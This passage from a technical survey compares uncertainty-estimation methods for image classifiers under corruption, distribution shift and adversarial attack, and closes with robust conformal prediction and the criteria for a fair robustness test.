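Researchers cannot tell from a method's design what it detects in practice, so they apply many methods to the same network, change the images and compare the uncertainty scores.

### Calibration as corruption grows

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of this kind in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of simulated corruption at five intensities, which gave 80 altered test sets for each dataset. As corruption grew, calibration got worse with every method, but by very different amounts. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in points. The upper quartile is the error that a quarter of the altered test sets exceeded.

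| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 10.2 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| MC dropout | 4.3 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Dropout in the last layer only | 7.1 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 29.2 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 11.0 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling came close to the ensemble on the median test set but was 7 points worse at the upper quartile, as one would expect from a correction fitted to clean images.

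Ensembles seem to outperform single networks because they average different networks, not because they have more parameters. When Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks, the larger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the improvement.

A low calibration error does not guarantee good predictions. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a prediction that gives 100% to the right label, so lower is better. On corrupted ImageNet images, the median Brier score was 0.667 for the ensemble, 0.733 for plain softmax and 0.754 for MC dropout. MC dropout's confidence was better calibrated than plain softmax's, but its predictions were slightly worse overall.

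Results on easy datasets were also a poor guide to harder ones. Variational inference did best on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, but the researchers struggled to make it work on ImageNet.

### What newer networks changed

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared networks instead of methods, measuring the calibration of 180 models from 16 families. These included vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not use the sliding filters of a ResNet. On ImageNet-C, calibration worsened more slowly for these two families than for the others, both with and without temperature scaling. For some families the decline was so slow that the loss of accuracy probably matters more in practice.

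Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on shifted ones. Ovadia and colleagues got a different result when they doubled the number of filters, but that test varied only the width of one architecture on CIFAR-10.

More training data did not explain the improvement. Minderer and colleagues pretrained the same ResNet design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the three versions had calibration errors of 1.85, 1.82 and 1.85 points, respectively, on clean ImageNet images. They suspect that the network's design matters more, though they did not isolate which part is responsible.

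The two papers also differ on whether calibration on clean images predicts calibration on shifted ones, but their findings can both be true. Ovadia and colleagues compared methods and found that it usually did not, while Minderer and colleagues compared network designs and found that it did. Temperature scaling can correct the clean-image calibration of almost any network without changing how the network responds to fog, whereas a different design also changes that response.

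Minderer and colleagues found that a modern network is better calibrated on its own than a 2019 ResNet. They did not test ensembles or MC dropout, so their results don't show whether averaging several modern networks would still improve calibration.

### Nineteen methods on the same network

Engineers use uncertainty scores for other tasks besides calibration. Mucsányi and colleagues tested 19 methods on 13 tasks and metrics, including calibration, spotting errors, detecting corrupted images and matching human disagreement. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The ImageNet results cover 18 methods because one distance-based method was too unstable and needed too much memory there.

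Methods that produce several predictions per image need a rule for combining them into one score, such as the entropy of the average prediction or the mutual information. Mucsányi and colleagues tried 14 rules and reported the best one for each task. This choice favours ensembles and Bayesian methods over plain softmax, so any failure to beat softmax is stronger evidence against them.

### The two kinds of uncertainty stay mixed

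Mucsányi and colleagues first tested whether the entropy decomposition separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They computed the rank correlation between the two terms. This is 1 if both terms put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the 12 methods that allow the decomposition, the correlation was 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. A second decomposition, based on a different family of formulas, also produced strongly correlated terms.

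With correlations this high, the epistemic term cannot reliably separate unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones. An engineer who uses it to choose unfamiliar images for labelling will also collect many ambiguous ones, for which another label adds little information.

Some of the correlation comes from the shortage of ambiguous images in ImageNet. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues compared human disagreement with the models' epistemic scores from the second decomposition and found a correlation of at most 0.45. Artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the dataset did not lower the correlation between the two terms much.

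When the training set grew from 10% to 100% of CIFAR-10, a deep ensemble's average epistemic term fell by 77% and its average aleatoric term fell by 64%. Wimmer and colleagues had objected to the aleatoric term falling as training data grows.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested how aleatoric scores behave on unfamiliar data. They trained small networks to predict a wavy curve with noise that grows along the horizontal axis. The training data covered values from 0 to 10, and the test data continued to 15, where the true noise is about one and a half times as large as at 10. Ensembles and Flipout, a form of variational inference, predicted a constant noise level beyond 10 and so underestimated the aleatoric uncertainty there. A single network without any epistemic estimate did predict the rise.

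This experiment involves predicting a number. To test image classification, the researchers used photographs of faces, each labelled by ten annotators with one of eight emotions. They trained the networks on the full spread of answers and looked at the five test images with the most disagreement. The aleatoric probabilities mostly resembled the annotators' answers, while the epistemic ones varied widely between methods. Flipout showed no epistemic uncertainty even when its answer was wrong.

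The five faces resemble the training images, so they cannot show how aleatoric scores behave on unfamiliar photographs. The claim that these scores fail outside the training data therefore rests on the curve experiment. The claim is plausible for images too, given how heteroscedastic classifiers learn their noise estimates.

### Matching human disagreement

Mucsányi and colleagues tested aleatoric uncertainty directly on photographs by comparing each method's score with the spread of human labels in ImageNet-ReaL, the reassessed labels from Beyer and colleagues. Almost all methods had a rank correlation between 0.37 and 0.46. No method stood out, and plain softmax did about as well as methods with a separate output for noise. A correlation of 1 was impossible because the annotators agreed completely on many images, creating ties that a continuous score cannot match.

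On CIFAR-10, where the reference was the human answers in CIFAR-10H, the methods ranked quite differently, with a correlation of only 0.08 between the rankings on the two datasets. A network with an extra output that predicts whether its answer is right did best on average. The two teams collected their human labels differently, so part of the difference in rankings may come from the reference rather than the methods.

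### Detecting corrupted images

To test estimates of epistemic uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues mixed clean ImageNet images with an equal number of corrupted images from ImageNet-C at severity 2. A good epistemic score should be higher on the corrupted images because the network did not see them in training.

The Mahalanobis distance method did best. DDU, which relies on a very similar idea, did worst, with an AUROC of 0.675. The main reason is probably that the Mahalanobis method learned how to weight its scores using a held-out set that contained severity-2 corruptions. None of the other methods saw corrupted images in advance.

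The tuned method lost its advantage when the corruption changed. Deep and shallow ensembles overtook it at severity 3, and it fell below plain softmax at severities 4 and 5, even though stronger corruption should be easier to detect. Such tuning could help an engineer who knows exactly which degradation to expect, but a car's designers cannot predict how thick the fog will be.

Other rules for combining an ensemble's predictions often worked better than mutual information, the formula's epistemic term. With mutual information, the shallow ensemble detected corrupted images no better than plain softmax did.

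Some evidence still supports pairing the Mahalanobis score with a separate aleatoric score. The correlation between the Mahalanobis and softmax scores was only 0.15, compared with at least 0.78 between the two terms of the entropy formula. However, the tuning set contained corrupted images, which limits how far this result generalizes.

### Detectors on photographs in changing light

A classifier can still be right about a changed image, so detecting the change is different from detecting an error. Baek and colleagues showed this with ImageNet-ES, their photographs of a screen under different lamps and camera settings. EfficientNet-B0 correctly classifies more than half of the photographs taken with manual camera settings, and a detector that rejected every changed photograph would discard all of those correct answers. A more useful detector would reject only the photographs that the network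 misclassifies.

Baek and colleagues tested five detectors by this standard on EfficientNet-B0:

- the maximum softmax probability;
- ODIN, which adds a temperature and a small change to the image;
- ReAct, which caps unusually strong features;
- ASH, which removes many of the weaker features;
- ViM, which combines the logits with a measure of how far the features depart from those of the training images.

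The test photographs covered 54 combinations of lamp and camera settings, with 1,000 photographs for each. For softmax and ODIN, the average score followed the network's accuracy fairly well from one setting to the next. The relationship was weaker for the three newer detectors, ReAct, ViM and ASH. ViM accepted many photographs from settings in which the network got almost nothing right. Softmax, ODIN and ReAct consistently had better F1 scores, which combine missed errors and false alarms, than ViM and ASH.

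The order reversed when the test images came from classes absent from the network's training data. ViM was the best of the five detectors on these images, drawn from five datasets, including one of textures and one of plants and animals. Newer detectors have thus improved at detecting unfamiliar classes, the task their designers usually test, but may have become worse at detecting bad photographs of familiar ones.

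Baek and colleagues attribute ViM's errors to unfamiliar features. Very dark photographs may add to the problem, since an image with few visible features also has few that look unusual. The experiment used one camera and a screen, and did not include ensembles or MC dropout. Its result still agrees with the researchers' later reasons for using confidence in Lens.

### Spotting errors as accuracy falls

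On clean ImageNet images, most methods in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark detected errors about as well as plain softmax, with AUROCs within 0.014 of softmax's. Two evidential methods did considerably better, but their networks were less accurate, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers required the networks to have similar accuracy.

The score for selective prediction was accuracy averaged over every possible share of declined images. All methods except Mahalanobis scored above 0.91 out of 1, and only a few beat plain softmax. The evidential methods did worse on this measure because they made more errors, which lowers the score even when a method recognises its errors well. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation ranked errors no better than softmax but were much better calibrated.

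As image corruption increased to severity 5, accuracy on ImageNet fell below 25%, yet the AUROC for detecting errors hardly changed. The exception was Mahalanobis, which was poor at detecting errors from the start. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's much wider range of images makes the scores more robust.

This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, who found that uncertainty estimates got worse with corruption on both datasets. Much of the conflict comes from what each team measured, because a classifier can keep a high AUROC while becoming badly overconfident. Mucsányi and colleagues also reported stable calibration on ImageNet, but their main comparison covers only severity 1, while Ovadia and colleagues' results extend to severity 5.

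A stable AUROC also does not make the system safe. Suppose a classifier gets 250 of 1,000 heavily corrupted images right and declines the 500 with the highest uncertainty scores. Even if every error has a higher score than every correct answer, 250 of the 500 remaining answers are wrong. To remove all the errors, the system would have to decline 750 images, and its operators would need to know that conditions had become that bad.

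The methods' rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had a correlation of 0.5 or less for 9 of the 13 metrics. Many papers test a new method only on small images such as those in CIFAR-10, and these results are weak evidence of whether the method will also perform best on larger photographs.

### Web-scale and vision-language classifiers

CLIP and similar vision-language models can classify images without training on labelled examples of the classes, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The model compares the image with the name of each class and chooses the closest match. An uncertainty method designed for a network trained on one fixed dataset might work differently with these models.

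Studies disagree on how well calibrated zero-shot CLIP is. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy, while LeVine and colleagues, cited in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), found it miscalibrated. The choice of test images may explain part of the difference. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average zero-shot calibration error of 4.4 points across ten specialised datasets. The error was 1.6 points on a set of everyday objects and 9.1 on satellite images.

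Engineers often adapt these models to a task, which can change their calibration. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning* covers models with text prompts tuned on labelled images. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) covers five methods that adapt the model to each test image as it arrives. Both papers use the shifted test sets ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch (a set of drawings). None of these isolates the effect of light, fog or camera motion.

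*Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) is closer to the earlier corruption tests because it measures how well different scores detect CLIP's errors on ImageNet-C, as well as on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. Its method learns the spread of image features within each class from ImageNet's training images. The paper acknowledges that ImageNet-A is so different from these images that it exposes the limits of scores learned from them.

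In *On the Generalization of Representation Uncertainty in Earth Observation*, Kondylatos, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added a small network to vision transformers and trained it to predict the loss. They used its predictions as uncertainty scores on new datasets without further training. Scores learned on ImageNet did not transfer reliably to satellite and aerial images, while scores learned on satellite or aerial images worked across new regions and tasks. These worked best when each pixel covered a similar area of ground in the training and test images.

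The transformers' image features transferred about equally well in both cases, so the failure came from the part that estimates uncertainty. A classifier's uncertainty score can therefore stop being useful in a new setting even if its features remain useful.

*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) argues more broadly that methods which add an uncertainty score to a finished vision-language model often work poorly when the data shifts, because the score depends on fixed properties of the model or its original data. The paper leaves out deep ensembles because they require too much computation for large models. That is reasonable when computing power is limited, but deep ensembles had the best results in Ovadia and colleagues' tests.

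On smaller networks, *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its new calibration method had a lower error than most alternatives at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Rankings carried over poorly from CIFAR-10 in Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, so the method needs testing on larger images before anyone can compare it with the ImageNet results.

Larger networks keep their calibration better under corruption, which weakens the 2019 warning about plain softmax. However, the newer studies do not overturn the earlier ones, because none of them repeats the full range of methods and tasks on a web-scale classifier. Several also test a method proposed in the same paper and compare it with fewer alternatives than the 2024 benchmark did.

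### Matching methods to sources

The table below combines these comparisons with the earlier label audits and video tests. "Supported" means that a method did best, or about as well as the best, in a relevant test, not that it is reliable enough for use in a clinic or a car.

The entries for weather and camera motion rely mostly on Ovadia and colleagues, whose summary results average fog, snow and motion blur together with other corruptions such as noise and compression. A method could have the best average and still do badly in fog. The evidence on wrong labels comes from Northcutt and colleagues' audit, which used classifiers to help people find errors but did not compare them with other uncertainty methods. The Mahalanobis method was also meant to detect attacks, but none of these comparisons included an attacker, so the last two cells in its row are empty.

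| Source | Method intended | Method supported by tests | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Heteroscedastic classifiers, for random errors | Softmax probability of the given label, from a network that did not train on that label | Weak: reviewers found a problem with about half of the flagged ImageNet labels, and networks can share the annotators' errors |
| Ambiguous images | Softmax entropy, heteroscedastic classifiers | Plain softmax and most other methods, about equally | Moderate: correlations of 0.37 to 0.46 with human disagreement on ImageNet, but a different ranking on CIFAR-10 |
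| Lighting | Ensembles, MC dropout, distance methods | Softmax confidence and ODIN, for spotting errors | Moderate: real photographs, but one camera, a screen and no ensembles |
| Weather | Ensembles, MC dropout, distance methods | Deep ensembles, for calibration | Moderate for simulated weather, though only as part of an average; none for real weather |
| Camera motion | Ensembles, test-time augmentation | Deep ensembles, for calibration under simulated blur | Weak: neither intended method predicted the variation between real video frames well |
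| Adversarial change | Mahalanobis distance | | |

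## Uncertainty estimates under attack

Several researchers have argued that adversarial images reliably raise a classifier's uncertainty, which would let a system decline to classify them, as it does with blurred photographs. Whether the uncertainty rises reliably depends on how strong the attack is and whether the attacker also targets the uncertainty score.

### The case that attacks raise uncertainty

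If natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, an attack may move an image out of that part, to where the training data no longer determine the answer. Models that fit the training data equally well should then disagree, which raises epistemic uncertainty.

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, tested this with four Bayesian networks trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. As a one-step gradient attack grew stronger, accuracy fell, while entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled predictions that differed from the majority all rose. Random noise had a similar effect on uncertainty, but some of the networks were confident about images of pure noise.

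In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) tested how well uncertainty estimates from a ResNet with MC dropout separated attacked photographs of cats and dogs from clean and noisy ones. Under two many-step attacks, mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, was usually higher for the attacked photographs (AUROC 0.66 to 0.73). Entropy, which measures total uncertainty, was nearly always lower for them (AUROC 0.05 to 0.07).

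Smith and Gal also point out that mutual information, the epistemic term, cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction. If an attack pushes this prediction to 99% for one class and 1% for another, mutual information can be at most 0.08 bits.

Ogonna, Adeniran and Adeyemo (2024) argue in *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* that attacks change the distribution of an image's pixels and so raise uncertainty, especially epistemic uncertainty. Their short review reports no experiments. They also accept that attacks can cause overconfidence, and in their own example the prediction for a photograph changes from "dog" at 71.2% to "cat" at 83.4%. The introduction swaps the usual labels, calling data uncertainty epistemic and model uncertainty aleatoric, but the later definitions are standard, so the claim about epistemic uncertainty concerns what the model has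 not learned.

### Checking the evidence

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reports several errors in Smith and Gal's code, including cropping the noisy photographs wrongly and applying softmax twice. As a result, the network accepted noisy photographs and rejected both clean and attacked ones, which made detection look better than it was. With the errors fixed, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

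Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on sets of half clean and half attacked images. They let each network decline between 0% and 99% of the images and averaged its accuracy on the rest. Suppose a network gets every clean image right and every attacked one wrong. It scores about 85% if it declines the attacked images first, 50% if it declines at random, and about 15% if it declines the clean ones first. (The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5% for the two extremes, which treats the accuracy curve as a straight line.)

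On CIFAR-10, three Bayesian ResNets scored 77% to 85% under a one-step attack but only 20% to 23% under a 40-step attack. The one-step scores look better partly because the networks still classified 26% to 44% of those attacked images correctly. The 40-step attack targeted only the label, yet the networks became more confident about attacked images than about clean ones. When the attack also targeted the uncertainty score, the results changed little, to about 20%.

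The main exception was a network trained with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Under the 40-step attack, it scored 63% on MNIST but 48% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The method is also too slow for large networks.

### Why both findings can hold

An attack that changes the predicted label has to move the image across the boundary between two classes, where uncertainty is high. Suppose a two-class classifier gives "stop" a probability of 95%, and an attack lowers this to 50% and then to 1%. The entropy of the prediction rises from 0.29 bits to 1 bit and then falls to 0.08 bits. A system that rejects images with an entropy above 0.5 bits would reject the image at 50% but accept it at 1%.

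The epistemic term can follow the same path, because two models may cross the boundary at different points and disagree only in between.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, observed this rise and fall in networks trained on CIFAR-10. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that uncertainty tracks attack strength only in the range where the prediction begins to change. A weak attack may therefore raise the uncertainty score and a stronger one bring it back down, even if neither attacker knows about the score.

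An attacker who knows about the uncertainty score can try to evade it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested an early detector based on MC dropout. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the images from two weaker attacks and 75% from a stronger one. According to Ledda and colleagues, an attack designed to evade this detector succeeded 98% of the time on CIFAR-10, but it needed notably large changes to the images.

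### Changing the confidence but not the label

An attacker can also do harm without causing new errors. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, altered ImageNet photographs to lower confidence in correct predictions and raise it in wrong ones, while keeping every predicted label the same. Monitoring accuracy alone would not detect such an attack.

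They measured the error rate among accepted images, averaged over every possible share of declined images. The results below are for changes of at most 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3 steps out of 255. The attacker could see the target's predicted labels but not its parameters, and designed the changes using other networks. The column for random declining gives each classifier's overall error rate.

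| Classifier and confidence score | No attack | Under attack | Declining at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 7.0% | 43.7% | 24.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0, softmax | 6.9% | 18.5% | 22.3% |
| Ensemble of five ResNet-50s | 6.4% | 27.9% | 22.4% |
| VGG16, MC dropout | 8.6% | 18.9% | 26.8% |

For ResNet-50 and the ensemble, declining the images with the lowest confidence became worse than declining images at random. These rows are not a fair ranking of the methods, because the attacker designed the changes on ResNet-50s, which resemble the first and third targets most. When the attacker instead used networks of other designs, the ensemble's average error rate was 18.2%.

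Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with an extra output trained to decide which images to decline. This time the attacker knew the network's parameters. A version trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 64.8% of the test images, and the attack raised its error rate on accepted images from 0.12% to 7.96%. The attack made the network accept nearly all the images it misclassified. These were 5.17% of the test set, so accepting every one would give an error rate of 5.17/64.8, or 7.98%.

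This attack is limited in practice because the attacker needs to know which predictions are correct, or have another model that can guess well. Adversarial training did not help much against it, perhaps because it trains a network to keep its label under attack rather than to rank its predictions by reliability.

### Unfamiliar images accepted with high confidence

For an image that fits none of the classes, the attacker does not need a correct label, because any confident answer is wrong. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, showed letters to networks trained on digits, and photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The networks declined any image on which their confidence was below 90%. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images declined before and after small changes:

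| Method | Letters | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44% → 26% | 53% → about 40% |
| DUQ (distance to class centres) | 98% → 78% | 100% → 72% |
| DUE (Gaussian process) | 69% → 1% | 95% → 81% |
| SNGP | 80% → 17% | 90% → 2% |

SNGP had been among the better detectors of unfamiliar images but became one of the worst under attack. DUE's results depended heavily on the dataset, so good results on one dataset are only weak evidence that it will work on another.

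Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles in one step and the other methods in ten, which may be why the ensembles seem to hold up fairly well. With changes four times as large, the ensemble declined 76% of the house numbers, more than with no attack, probably because a single large step overshoots the region where confidence is highest. DUQ, which faced the ten-step attack, declined only 4% with changes of that size.

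Ledda and colleagues tested ensembles against a stronger attack that used full knowledge of the networks solely to lower their uncertainty. They compared five-network ensembles, MC dropout and DUQ on a mixture of familiar CIFAR-10 images and unfamiliar CIFAR-100 ones. As the changes to the unfamiliar images grew, the methods lost their ability to detect those images, and some began to decline to classify familiar images before unfamiliar ones.

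They concluded that ensembles were the least robust method and MC dropout tended to be the most robust. On familiar images, changes of up to 8/255 reduced the variance between an ensemble's predictions to about a millionth, compared with about a ten-thousandth for a network trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than a single ResNet-50, and larger ensembles more resilient than smaller ones. The two teams' findings are compatible because an ensemble can rank its errors better than a single network and still lose more of its variance than MC dropout does. The teams also used different datasets and sizes of change.

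Ledda and colleagues also describe, but did not test, attacks that aim to raise uncertainty so that people stop relying on the system. In a screening programme, such an attack could send large numbers of healthy patients to specialists.

### Prediction sets that allow for an attack

Ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee under attack because it is calibrated on unaltered images. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee for changes within a stated limit by including more labels in each prediction set.

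In the earlier example, the ordinary set included every label with a score of at most q = 0.85, where the score is one minus the label's probability. If no allowed change to the image can raise a score by more than M, the robust set includes every label with a score of at most q + M. If the correct label would have been in the ordinary set for the clean image, it is also in the robust set for the attacked image. The robust set therefore still contains the correct label at least 90% of the time.

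With M = 0.05, the threshold rises to 0.90, and a sign with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% gets the set {stop, yield} instead of {stop}. With M = 0.15, the threshold reaches 1 and every set includes every label. An attack on an ordinary network can push the correct label's probability almost to zero, so M is usually too large for the sets to be useful. The method therefore needs a classifier whose scores provably change little when the image changes slightly.

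Randomised smoothing provides one if it averages the scores of the noisy copies instead of taking a vote on the label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a change of Euclidean length r can raise an average score s to at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) + r/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Applying this formula to the threshold q gives the robust threshold. The table shows the result for σ = 0.5 and q = 0.85:

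| Limit r | Lowest probability that keeps a label in the set | Most labels a set can hold, with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 6 |
| 0.25 | 6.2% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 47 |
| 1 | 0.12% | More than 800 |

Most sets will be smaller than these maximums, especially when the classifier is confident. But the noise tends to raise q, and using a limited number of copies requires a further safety margin.

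Recent work has reduced the computation and the size of the sets. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) reports that earlier methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each image to keep the sets acceptably small. Its method gives smaller sets with about 150 copies on CIFAR-10. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) avoids noisy copies by designing the network so that its outputs can change no faster than the image does. It reports smaller sets and less computation than earlier methods, including on ImageNet.

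The guarantee covers only changes within the chosen limit, so it does not extend to a large sticker or to fog. It also does not stop an attacker from making the sets larger, which could overload the people who handle uncertain cases.

### What a fair test must include

In a fair test, the attacker must know how the system measures uncertainty and when it declines to classify an image. The test should cover attacks that make the system accept wrong answers, decline right ones, or accept unfamiliar images. Every method should face an attack of comparable strength, which the ensembles in Zeng and colleagues' comparison did not.

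An attack may fail only because the test was faulty. Feng and colleagues re-examined an earlier claim that a Bayesian network kept 97% accuracy on MNIST under a many-step attack. Extremely large logits had given the attack no usable gradient on many images, and the code had applied softmax twice. With these problems fixed, accuracy under attack was about 2%. One check is to let the attack change the images much more. If the defence still seems to hold, the attack may only be lacking a usable gradient.

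The results should include the error rate among accepted images and the share of clean images declined, both measured at a threshold fixed before the attack. AUROC alone gives neither. A test of robust conformal prediction should report set size as well as coverage, because a method that returns every label for every image has 100% coverage. The comparison should also include plain softmax. It should include the Mahalanobis distance as well, which none of these experiments tested.
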